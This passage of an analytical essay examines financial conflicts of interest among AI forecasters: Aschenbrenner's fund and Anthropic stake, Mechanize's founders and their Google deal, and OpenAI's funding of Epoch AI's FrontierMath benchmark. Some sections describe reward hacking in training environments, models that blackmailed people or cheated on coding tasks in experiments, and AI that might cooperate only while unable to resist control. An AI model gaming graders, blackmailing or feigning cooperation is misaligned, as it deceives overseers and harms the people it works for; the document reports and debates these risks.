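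Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher who defended the fund to Goldman, called it a "theory of change", meaning a plan for influencing events. On this account, Aschenbrenner wanted investors to take him seriously, and managing money gave him credibility with them. The explanation is plausible, since banks and newspapers now pore over his letters. But Douglas is Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate, and he works for Anthropic, the fund's largest investment.

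Aschenbrenner's decision to put nearly all his wealth into the fund is good evidence that he believes his own timeline. It is weaker evidence about whether he still takes the dangers seriously, since a person can expect AGI soon, buy shares and privately fear the result. His stated views are a better answer to people who think he no longer does. According to *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, another posting of an essay by the blogger Philipp Dubach, he thinks the laboratories' existing plans for keeping AI under control will probably work. Someone with that view can consistently invest in AI while still warning about its risks, a possibility that his former colleague's two options left out.

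The same essay reports that when he left OpenAI, he gave up roughly $1 million of equity because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The figure comes from him. If it is accurate, he was willing in 2024 to lose a large sum to speak freely. The critic in the effective altruism community gave him credit for that. His decision then is weaker evidence about his behaviour now, when he manages other people's money as well as his own and has far more to lose.

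The accusation about China depends less on his investments than on whether the United States and China could cooperate. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that talk of a race "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". If each government hears that the other is racing, both have a reason to start. Aschenbrenner argues that a close race would be the most dangerous outcome, because neither side could pause for safety without risking falling behind. With a comfortable lead, he argues, the United States could slow down at the critical moment and negotiate from strength. His advice gains time if China would race whatever Americans wrote, but if China would have accepted limits, he may have helped to prevent a better outcome.

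Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, worried about how politicians would use the essay. He told Goldman that people who wanted to accelerate AI at all costs would cite it "even if Leopold doesn't believe that". The essay would have this influence even if Aschenbrenner had never bought a share. The critic who raised the problem of incentives also expected the essay's effect on governments to matter more than the fund.

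### Comparing his timelines with other people's

Comparing Aschenbrenner with forecasters who run no fund is a rough test of whether his investments have shaped his timeline. The most useful comparison is with Daniel Kokotajlo, who put his own OpenAI equity at risk when he left the company. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. A year later, Aschenbrenner still expected automated AI researchers by the end of 2027.

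The difference could come from the fund or from a different reading of the evidence. Kokotajlo's estimate is also a year older than Aschenbrenner's and predates the mathematical proofs and other results of 2026 that Aschenbrenner relies on. A forecaster with no investments might well have moved to an earlier date after seeing them. The Metaculus median of about 2033 dates from early 2026, so it has the same problem.

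In posts quoted in am730's *「AI股神」看淡SpaceX及Tesla 馬斯克反擊借旗下AI爆粗嘲諷* (2026), Elon Musk agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence and robots would vastly exceed all human activity, but said that the exact timing mattered immensely to investors. Musk also has large interests in AI. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that his company SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month.

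Musk also claimed that Aschenbrenner had told him he was optimistic about SpaceX, although the letter lists SpaceX among the companies that would lose most of their value because of superintelligence. Only Musk has described this conversation. Even if he is right, Aschenbrenner could sincerely hold both views about different periods, as he does about Nvidia. He thinks Nvidia will sell more chips than analysts expect over the next few years, but that AI able to design chips will then destroy its advantage.

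Aschenbrenner's response to bad news about Anthropic reveals more than the dates alone. The company's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only about 47% in the third. According to Freedom Bunker, he dismisses this in the letter as ordinary lumpiness, the kind to expect in one quarter out of five. He may be right, since one quarter is little evidence and 47% is still extraordinary growth. But an investor with half his fund in the company would also be tempted to read the figures this way. If growth slows again, the explanation will be harder to defend.

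Aschenbrenner disagrees with other investors most sharply about revenue, where his fund has most at stake. He reports that professional investors expect Anthropic's annualised revenue to be between $120 billion and $200 billion at the end of 2027. His own figure, according to Hindustan Times, is as high as $1.2 trillion, six to ten times theirs. To reach that from $81 billion in October 2026, Anthropic would have to grow by about 78% every quarter. He did not adopt the largest estimate available, $6 trillion for the two laboratories, which came from fitting a curve to past growth and which he called naive.

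Anyone will be able to check the revenue forecast in early 2028, an advantage it has over a forecast of AGI. According to Mint, he wrote that within a year either his fund or the market would have "an extraordinary amount of egg on the face". A large shortfall would not prove that his investments had misled him, but the error would be in the direction that favours them. If Anthropic comes close to $1.2 trillion, critics will have to accept that he saw something most investors missed.

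### What restrictions on AI would cost him

Investors read the letter in the same week as a new essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the essay as a five-part plan for AI legislation, along with steps Anthropic has already taken on its own. Aschenbrenner had estimated that even if such restrictions were "heavy", Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $420 billion by the end of 2027.

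His two figures let us estimate how much he could lose from regulation. Suppose that the fund has $5 billion of Anthropic shares, that their price reflects expected revenue of $160 billion (the middle of the range he attributes to investors), and that their value changes in proportion to revenue. The table gives the result for each forecast and the quarterly growth Anthropic would need from October 2026.

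| Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 | Growth needed per quarter | Value of the $5 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion (investors' low estimate) | 9% | $3.8 billion |
| $200 billion (investors' high estimate) | 21% | $6.3 billion |
| $420 billion (Aschenbrenner, heavy restrictions) | 42% | $13.1 billion |
| $1.2 trillion (Aschenbrenner, without them) | 78% | $37.5 billion |

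Heavy restrictions would cost the fund about $24 billion, or 65% of what the stake would otherwise be worth, but would still leave it with more than two and a half times its money. This is how Aschenbrenner can write that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade". He thinks investors expect so little progress that even a slowed industry would exceed their expectations. He is claiming that AI investors would do well under regulation compared with current prices, though on his own numbers they would do much better without heavy restrictions.

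Aschenbrenner puts the chance of a total ban, after some AI catastrophe, at 10%, and thinks shares could then fall by 80%. Restrictions that prevented the catastrophe would protect the stake as well as reduce its growth. But even if a ban made the shares worthless, accepting a 65% loss to avoid it would make financial sense only if the ban were more than 65% likely. On the same assumption, lighter rules that reduced Anthropic's revenue by 5% and cut the chance of a ban from 10% to 2% would raise the expected value of the stake by about 3%.

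An investor who believed these numbers would therefore have a financial reason to support modest safety rules and oppose severe ones. If Aschenbrenner recommends modest rules or argues against strict limits on how fast laboratories can develop AI, his advice will match his financial interest, but that would not show that he was insincere. Advice in favour of strict limits would be stronger evidence that he was sincere, because it would cost him money.

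The assumption that value moves in proportion to revenue is crude. Restrictions might only delay revenue, which would make the loss smaller than 65%. They might also protect Anthropic's profits by burdening its competitors more. But investors pay more for fast-growing companies, so a slowdown could reduce the price proportionally more than it reduces revenue. The fund also owns shares and options in companies that sell computing power and memory, which could suffer badly if the government limited the training of new models.

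The revenue figures are the larger uncertainty. Growth of 42% a quarter is close to what Anthropic achieved in the third quarter of 2026 without heavy restrictions, so the restricted forecast assumes that government limits would barely slow the company. econjared (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, calculates that Anthropic would need annual revenue of $519 billion by 2031 to justify a value of $2 trillion, and considers even that unrealistic. Aschenbrenner expects a heavily restricted Anthropic to reach four-fifths of that revenue by the end of 2027. If investors' lower estimates are right and restrictions still reduced revenue by 65%, the company would earn $42 billion to $70 billion, less than it does now. Aschenbrenner's confidence that he can profit under regulation therefore depends on his optimism about AI.

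### Whether his advice has changed with his holdings

The policies in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay would not all clearly have benefited his fund. Tighter security costs laboratories money and slows their research, and he had argued for it at OpenAI before he had a fund. A government project would need vast numbers of chips and power plants, which would help the suppliers whose shares he planned to buy. But it could hurt owners of private laboratories, because the government might take control of the technology or limit profits.

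Philipp Dubach (2026) offers an explanation of Aschenbrenner's advice that does not involve money. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he argues that Aschenbrenner applies the same forecasting method to computing power, great-power competition and the problem of controlling AI, and that all three forecasts lead him to a single decisive event. Dubach thinks these conclusions fit together badly, because someone so optimistic about controlling AI should not need to demand that the government confine its development to secure facilities by 2028. If Dubach is right, Aschenbrenner's advice follows from his forecasts, even where it conflicts with his general sympathies for free markets.

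A government takeover would probably be worse for Aschenbrenner now than when he wrote the essay, because his fund has held a stake in Anthropic since early 2025. His forecast of $1.2 trillion also makes a takeover easier to imagine. Hindustan Times remarks that the state would surely end up controlling a single firm so dominant in the economy. Whether he still wants a national project is therefore a useful test of his independence. Published accounts of the letter describe political intervention mainly as a risk to investments, but he was writing to investors, who had paid him to think about such risks. If he drops the proposal in his public writing, he should tell readers why.

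### Personal and media ties

Hindustan Times calls Aschenbrenner "doubly long" on Anthropic because his fund holds a stake in the company and his wife, Avital Balwit, works for its chief executive. The marriage could give him confidential information to trade on, though he denies that the couple share any.

Less obviously, the marriage could make it harder for him to criticise Anthropic, Balwit's employer, or to notice reasons to. The company is campaigning for legislation to slow the industry down, so the marriage does not simply push him towards faster AI. There is also little sign that the relationship created his timeline. The two worked together at the FTX Future Fund in 2022, and in June 2024, the month he published his essay, Balwit wrote that she might have only about five years of work left before AGI ended employment as she knew it. They probably absorbed similar ideas from the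 same community.

Aschenbrenner's friends include people whom investors consult about AI. The fund has shared office space with Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews are widely followed in the industry, and with Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis. In a 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Patel introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend and said that he had learned much of what he knew about AI from Aschenbrenner, Douglas and Douglas's colleague Trenton Bricken. In the same interview, Aschenbrenner cited SemiAnalysis for details about GPT-4's training.

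Sharing an office isn't improper and probably helps everyone there learn quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how many independent opinions they are hearing. An investor might read Aschenbrenner's letter, hear similar views on Patel's podcast, find supporting figures from SemiAnalysis and conclude that three independent sources agree, when the people behind them may have discussed the question with each other. Patel does interview people with other views. Around the time the letter circulated, he released a conversation with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has expected AGI to take much longer.

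### The rise in SharonAI's shares

Aschenbrenner's writing can now move the price of his investments, at least in small companies. In the letter he argued that spare computing power would soon become far more valuable, and favoured SharonAI, an Australian company that rents it out. After the letter circulated over the last weekend of November, SharonAI's shares rose more than 50% within days.

After falling 58% in October, SharonAI's share price dropped another 11% in the first half of November, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). If the fund kept all 8.07 million shares it reported in September, its holding shrank from about $441 million to about $165 million. A 50% rise from that price would then have added roughly $82 million, leaving the holding worth little more than half its September value.

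An extra $82 million is less than 1% of the fund. The Anthropic stake would gain as much if Anthropic's shares rose by less than 2%, and nobody could confidently attribute a rise that small to a letter. So the effect of his words is easiest to see at SharonAI, but he might profit just as much from a small effect on Anthropic.

Aschenbrenner sent the letter to his clients, and it leaked, according to Báo Mới's *Bức thư gây chấn động từ nhân viên cũ OpenAI* (2026). The fund had disclosed the SharonAI holding in a public filing eight days before the date on the letter, so anyone who bought the shares could have known that he owned them in September, though not whether he still did. He could reasonably have expected a 167-page letter from a famous investor to leak, but there is no evidence that he wanted it to, or that he sold shares at the higher price. The fund's next filing, due in mid-February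 2027, will list what it held on 31 December. If the SharonAI holding has shrunk, the filing will not show whether he sold before or after the letter circulated.

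## Mechanize: forecasters who founded a company to automate work

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett worked on AI forecasting at the research institute Epoch AI. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that aims to automate all human work. They thought this could take 10 to 30 years, a much longer timeline than Aschenbrenner's. By August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with the company.

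### From Epoch AI to a startup

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch as a nonprofit in 2022, as Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025). Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month, so they would briefly work for a research institute that studied the AI industry while owning part of a company that sold to it.

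Mechanize said on its website that it wanted to "enable the full automation of the economy" and called the potential market "absurdly large". The founders illustrated its size by adding up wages, which total about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide.

Those figures measure what employers pay for labour now, which is much more than a company that automated it could expect to earn. If several firms sell AI that does the same job, competition will push the price down towards the cost of running the AI, and most of the savings will go to employers and their customers. Mechanize also planned to start with white-collar work before moving on to jobs that need robots. According to Aschenbrenner's November 2026 letter, white-collar workers earn about $30 trillion a year, half the founders' worldwide total. Still, a company that collected 0.01% of that $30 trillion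 would take in $3 billion a year.

Mechanize's investors include Patrick Collison of Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), which relays reporting by Business Insider. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* also lists Jeff Dean, who leads AI work at Google. Friedman and Collison also backed Aschenbrenner's fund, though the founders of the two ventures disagreed by a decade or more about when AI would transform the economy. Backing both can make sense because both could make money from the AI spending that comes before that transformation.

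Patel's investment matters because investors and researchers rely on his interviews for forecasters' views. He probably already had a stake in Besiroglu and Erdil's company when he interviewed them around the time of its launch, although accounts of its funding differ. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Friedman, Collison and Patel as investors in a $9.1 million funding round in 2026. But Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, which tracks company announcements, lists the investors in that round as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, which would mean that Patel had invested earlier. Patel's November 2026 conversation with Erdil and Kokotajlo presented two opposing timelines, but he had backed the company Erdil co-founded.

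The $9.1 million round valued Mechanize at $500 million, including the new money. The new investors received about 1.8% of the company, and the founders, their staff and the earlier backers kept the rest.

### How Mechanize's product trains an AI model

Mechanize builds reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where an AI model learns by trial and error and software scores each attempt. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) describes tasks that resemble an engineer's ordinary work, such as adding a feature, deploying an application or finding a bug in an unfamiliar program. The company does not sell a coding assistant to the public.

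To build an environment of this kind, engineers choose a task and set up a virtual computer with the program and tools a person would use. The model can read files, run code and see error messages on this computer without damaging anything outside it. The engineers then write a grader, often a set of hidden tests that check whether the new feature works and whether the model broke anything else.

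An AI laboratory has its model attempt the task many times. Suppose two of ten attempts pass and score 1, and the other eight score 0, so the average is 0.2. In one common method, the training software compares each attempt's score with that average. A passing attempt is 0.8 above it, so the software adjusts the model to make the steps in that attempt more likely. A failing attempt is 0.2 below it, so the software makes its steps slightly less likely. The laboratory repeats this over thousands of tasks, and the model gradually learns habits that work on programs it was not trained on.

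If all ten attempts fail or all ten pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Laboratories therefore need harder environments as their models improve, which gives a company like Mechanize repeat business.

A good grader is difficult to write. If a model finds a way to pass the tests without doing the work, it receives the same score as one that did the work properly, and training will then teach it to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. The problem is likely to be worse outside software. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* quotes Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who doubted that the method would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. For example, there is no test for whether a manager handled a dispute fairly that is comparable to checking whether a program runs.

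Most training environments in 2025 were also too simple, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. They had no internet access, realistic software or other AI agents, so models did not learn skills that carried over to real offices. Mechanize wanted to build richer environments, and started with software engineering because engineers can divide their work into separate tasks.

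The same kind of environment can test a model as well as train it. In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, which gives a coding model 24 hours to write from scratch an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console. An emulator lets one machine run software made for another. The company said existing public tests sometimes overstated and sometimes understated how well models could code.

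Mechanize told reporters that it worked with leading AI laboratories but could not name them because of confidentiality agreements. Its work may speed up AI more directly than most of Aschenbrenner's share trading did, because laboratories use its product to train their models. Better coding models can also help researchers build the next models, since much of AI research is writing and debugging software.

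How much Mechanize has sped up AI progress is harder to estimate. The Decoder notes that the large laboratories have built their own training environments since the first reasoning models. Mechanize had only about 35 employees in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). Without the company, laboratories would have made more environments themselves or bought them elsewhere, probably with some delay and at lower quality. Google's interest suggests that it could not easily match Mechanize's work with its own staff.

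### What critics objected to at the launch

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Besiroglu's announcement: "This is the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI!" She called him a traitor. Zvi wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that the founders had pivoted from their earlier work at an AI safety organisation. Epoch had taken money from donors who worried about AI risk, and some critics felt the founders were now using what they had learned there to speed up the technology.

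Another user on X thought the launch came close to confirming that Epoch's research had been "directly feeding into frontier capability work". The launch is poor evidence for that, because laboratories could already read Epoch's published research, whatever its staff did next. The founders' expertise, reputations and contacts would also have been valuable to an AI company even if no laboratory had ever used an Epoch paper.

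The complaint about donors' money is more persuasive, though it depends on what the donors meant to fund. Those who hoped to train people for careers in AI safety have more reason to feel let down than those who wanted published forecasts, which they received. But researchers change their minds, and an institute would have trouble hiring honest researchers if it expected them never to act on a changed view.

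Chris Leong's forum thread raises the worry that optimism about AI pays better than pessimism. Mechanize illustrates this only for optimism about AI's effects. Its founders doubted that full automation was a few years away, but they were optimistic about what it would do for people, and that optimism made it easier to start the company. Someone with the same skills and timeline who expected automation to end in disaster would have had a strong reason not to sell those skills.

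The founders' early replies were mostly about jobs. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that automation would raise wages because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". This is a reasonable account of partial automation, which makes people scarce in the tasks that remain, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's aim of full automation, which would leave no such roles. He added that even if wages fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. Anyone without property or shares would depend on whatever welfare governments decided to pay.

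Barnett made a more consistent argument to the *New York Times*. If society became much wealthier, he said, "I think that just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs." Tech Newsday notes that Mechanize had offered no detailed plan for workers who would lose their jobs, although the company has mentioned universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

### Whether the company shortened their timelines

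One might expect a founder's stake to shorten his timeline, because investors pay more for profits that arrive sooner. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay about 16 times as much for profits that begin in 10 years as for the same profits beginning in 30. A founder raising money on the promise of a $60 trillion market therefore has a reason to find the earlier date plausible.

But very short timelines would be bad for the business that Mechanize actually built. Aschenbrenner expects that in 2027 AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job. Such AI could probably design training environments too, and laboratories would then have little need for Mechanize. A forecast that automation will take decades is therefore compatible with the founders' interests.

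*AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles* relays the founders' estimate of 10 to 30 years from a *New York Times* interview. Counted from 2025, that is 2035 to 2055. Most people in the AI-risk debate would call that slow, since Kokotajlo's last estimate and the Metaculus median both put AGI before 2035.

The founders do, however, expect automation earlier than AI researchers in general. The 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour is about 60 years after the end of the founders' range. They seem cautious mainly because people compare their forecast of full automation with other people's forecasts of AGI, which is easier to reach.

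The range of 10 to 30 years dates from after the launch, so it is not enough on its own to show whether the company changed the founders' minds. Comparing it with the 30 to 40 years that a commenter in Leong's thread attributed to one founder does not establish that their timelines shortened, because that figure is second-hand, describes only one founder's view, and concerns AGI rather than full automation.

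The three founders have not predicted AGI within a few years, so owning an AI company probably doesn't reliably lead people to make that prediction. According to Distill Intelligence, the company's chief technology officer has argued that people's skill at routine tasks, adapting and handling disruptions limits what AI can do. Someone who wanted to exaggerate how soon AI will replace people would be unlikely to stress this, although the argument could also persuade laboratories that they need better training environments.

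### Their case that the danger is overstated

Founders of an AI company also have an interest in believing that AI is safe. If they thought it might kill everyone, they would find it hard to recruit staff or justify the work to themselves.

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics who said their work would destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they considered it the closest to a standard statement of the critics' case. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI with preferences very unlike ours, and that such systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their own goals.

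Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about current AI. The book's supporting material lists models that blackmailed people in experiments, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. The founders answer that such behavior is rare and reflects human failings, which a model could have learned from human writing. They argue that if a theory fits both friendly and unfriendly chatbots, friendly chatbots should at least count against it.

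They also reject the book's comparison with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having children, but humans also came to love ice cream, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to have equally unpredictable results. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could change the brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this makes AI training more like raising a child, whose values usually resemble those of the surrounding culture.

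Their most important disagreement is about whether engineers will have time to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because the first AI capable of defeating humanity must already be safe. The founders expect engineers to learn from many intermediate systems, which will be powerful enough to resist control in some situations but not in others. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched what went wrong and fixed it.

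The founders are right that a theory which could explain any result deserves less confidence. But good behaviour by weak models does little to show which position is right, because both sides expect it. A model that cannot win a fight has reason to cooperate whether or not it shares our values. Lessons from intermediate systems would help only if those systems revealed their faults and the fixes still worked on stronger ones. The founders would reply that nobody suspects a colleague who brings cookies of being a poisoner merely because a poisoner would bring them too. The comparison is partly fair, but we have long experience with colleagues and none with AI smarter than we are.

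The founders also chose to argue against a very confident claim, that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Refuting it does not show that the risk is small enough to ignore. Someone who put the risk at 10% could accept most of their essay and still think it wrong to hurry.

The essay favours their company, as one would expect if their stake had influenced them. But Barnett had made the same complaint in 2024, before the launch. In an online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, he wrote that its researchers' theories of doom appeared unfalsifiable. He put the chance of such a catastrophe this century below 20%, while several people at the institute seemed to put it above 80%. His stake in Mechanize therefore cannot have caused his basic view, though it might have made him more confident in it or more willing to campaign for it. His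 comments don't show when Besiroglu and Erdil reached the same opinion.

### Their case that nobody can stop automation

The founders had made a more sweeping argument a month earlier in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They called the choice between building AI that replaces workers and building tools that assist them a false one. They wrote that AI that fully replaces human labour "will inevitably be created" because it will be so much more useful than tools. In their view, people can decide only whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

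They support this with a general claim about history, that physical limits and economic incentives determine which technologies people develop and roughly in what order. In their view, humanity cannot steer towards some inventions and away from others.

The claim that the technology is coming anyway is convenient for people who own an automation company, because it means nobody can blame them for its existence. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, called the essay an example of intelligent people finding clever reasons to see themselves as heroes. That psychological explanation is impossible to check, but he also answers the argument itself. He writes that humanity is not well coordinated now but could become better at acting deliberately, and that a civilisation that did so could choose among technologies.

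In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also rejects the founders' determinism. He argues that people can choose to speed up some technologies relative to others, for instance those that help workers over those that replace them. Like the founders, Drago has started a company, so he may have his own commercial reasons to believe that people have this choice.

Even if the founders are right that automation is inevitable, that cannot justify what they did, because by their own account people can still decide how soon it comes. Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". Whether he should want that depends on what people would lose and gain from a delay. If automation makes everyone much richer and carries little danger, each year of delay is a serious loss. But another five years could be worth more than all the benefits of early automation if engineers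 still have to learn how to control powerful AI.

The founders' reply to critics therefore depends much more on their low estimate of the danger than on inevitability. Their own dates also range from 2035 to 2055, and a twenty-year difference would give governments time to pass laws and researchers time to improve safety methods.

Of their published claims, this one looks the most vulnerable to financial influence. It suits the company, and there is no dated statement from before the launch showing that the founders already believed it, as there is for Barnett's view on danger. But the timing alone does not show that money shaped the argument, since the founders may have started the company partly because they had already concluded that someone would.

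### The Google deal and what the founders gained

Business Insider reported on 5 August 2026 that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize. Four people who knew about the talks put the deal at more than $1.5 billion, though the details could still change. Both companies declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026).

Google planned to hire some of Mechanize's staff to develop and evaluate Google's models, and to pay for a licence to use Mechanize's technology, rather than buy the whole company. Mechanize would keep ownership and could go on selling to others. Google had made similar arrangements with the AI startups Character AI in 2024 and Windsurf in 2025. Companies sometimes choose this structure because regulators are less likely to review it than a full takeover.

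Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays a later Business Insider report. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google DeepMind in August. More than ten engineers reportedly moved with him. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue its other business. 新浪网 says Mechanize lost its founding team, but names only Besiroglu among those who left.

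The price Google paid is unclear. 新浪网 describes the terms as public but gives none, repeating only the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks. That figure is three times Mechanize's April valuation, so if Google had paid it all to shareholders, the $9.1 million that investors put in that month would have become about $27 million, and a founder with a 10% stake would have received $150 million. But part of the money may have gone to the engineers as pay, and part may have stayed in the company. The founders' shareholdings are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate what they made.

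Jeff Dean may also have gained from a payment by his own employer, if he still held his stake. There is no report that he took part in the negotiations.

The founders made this money because Google was struggling to match OpenAI and Anthropic at coding and wanted people who could help. Google would have had the same reason to pay whether full automation was 10 or 50 years away, so the founders did not need anyone to accept a forecast of AGI.

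The deal has changed Besiroglu's interests. He used to own a large part of a small company that depended on demand for training environments. He now works for Google, one of the laboratories whose progress Epoch measures, and large technology companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares. In judging his future forecasts, his job at Google probably matters more than any stake he still has in Mechanize.

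## Epoch AI: OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and the departure of Mechanize's founders

Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a difficult test for AI models, without telling most of them that OpenAI was paying for it. Tamay Besiroglu had to apologise on the institute's behalf three months before he launched Mechanize. When he and his colleagues left to start Mechanize, critics asked whether charitable donors had paid for the company's groundwork.

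### What Epoch does and who pays for it

Besiroglu, Jaime Sevilla and five others founded Epoch in 2022. When they announced it to the effective altruism community, they promised better forecasts of AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its staff collect data on AI models, chips and supercomputers, write benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and publish the scores. Sevilla, the director, writes in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society.

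People who disagree about AI use the same Epoch figures. Sevilla has said that both Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* rely heavily on them, though he agrees with neither. Epoch AI's listed clients include the British government, the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. An error in Epoch's data could therefore affect many forecasts that look independent.

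Most of Epoch's donations have come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Four early grants appear in the funder's records, which include Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* and *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* from Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
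| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| February 2025 | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |

These total $13.2 million. Epoch dates the last of them to April 2024, ten months earlier than Good Ventures does. Open Philanthropy had also given $42,000 to another charity, AI Safety Support, to expand a research group that Sevilla led. According to Epoch's list, Coefficient Giving has since made several larger grants, including $22.7 million in October 2026, bringing its total to about $47.8 million.

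In January 2025, when his fund was already trading, Aschenbrenner gave Epoch $200,000 to try out a new benchmark. Carl Shulman, who later became his director of research, had given $100,000 in 2023. Both sums are small compared with Coefficient Giving's, and there is no sign that they affected Epoch's results. But an investor who profits from fast AI progress has helped fund an institute that measures it.

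### How OpenAI came to own the problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, which Epoch kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train their models on them. A model that has seen a solution in training can repeat it without being able to solve the problem.

Nat Friedman, who later invested in Mechanize, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned them and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a set to be held back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

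More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to send problems by email or use online editors such as Overleaf. One of Epoch's contractors wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, that most contributors seemed to believe that only Epoch would run the test and that the answers would stay private.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. It had asked OpenAI beforehand for permission to disclose the funding, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2%. The same day, Epoch published a fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, the first to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch still did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had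 most of the solutions.

The contractor's post made the arrangement widely known in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Besiroglu replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing who was paying and what data OpenAI could see. He accepted that Epoch "should have negotiated harder" and called its communication with the mathematicians a mistake.

The contract explains only part of Epoch's silence. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but it later said it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some contributors this without naming the company. Sevilla wrote in June that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding to the contributors "who explicitly asked". The two accounts differ on whether any contributor was told OpenAI's name, but under either one, a mathematician who assumed the project was independent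 could have finished working on it without learning otherwise.

Some contributors would probably have refused the work if they had known of OpenAI's involvement. Commenters under the post argued that people worried about AI risk had thought they were building a warning system, but were actually giving a leading lab a better way to measure its progress. Others saw little harm in OpenAI's access and objected only to the secrecy.

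Epoch has not published what OpenAI paid. One commenter estimated that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems at the $300 to $1,000 each offered in Epoch's job advertisements. For the 300 problems that OpenAI commissioned, the same method gives a minimum of about $200,000, mostly for a project leader's salary.

### What o3's score showed

The jump from 2% to 25% within weeks was striking evidence of fast progress, and OpenAI used it in its marketing. But OpenAI had run the test itself, on problems it had the solutions to. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine, but according to The Decoder, he said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI could not have prepared for.

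Glazer also thought OpenAI had no reason to lie about its internal results. This argument is less persuasive for a result the company published, because high scores attract attention and investment, as The Decoder points out. A false claim would still have been risky, since employees could have exposed it and outsiders could test the model after its release. Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems.

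Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on FrontierMath. Several commenters wanted the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing.

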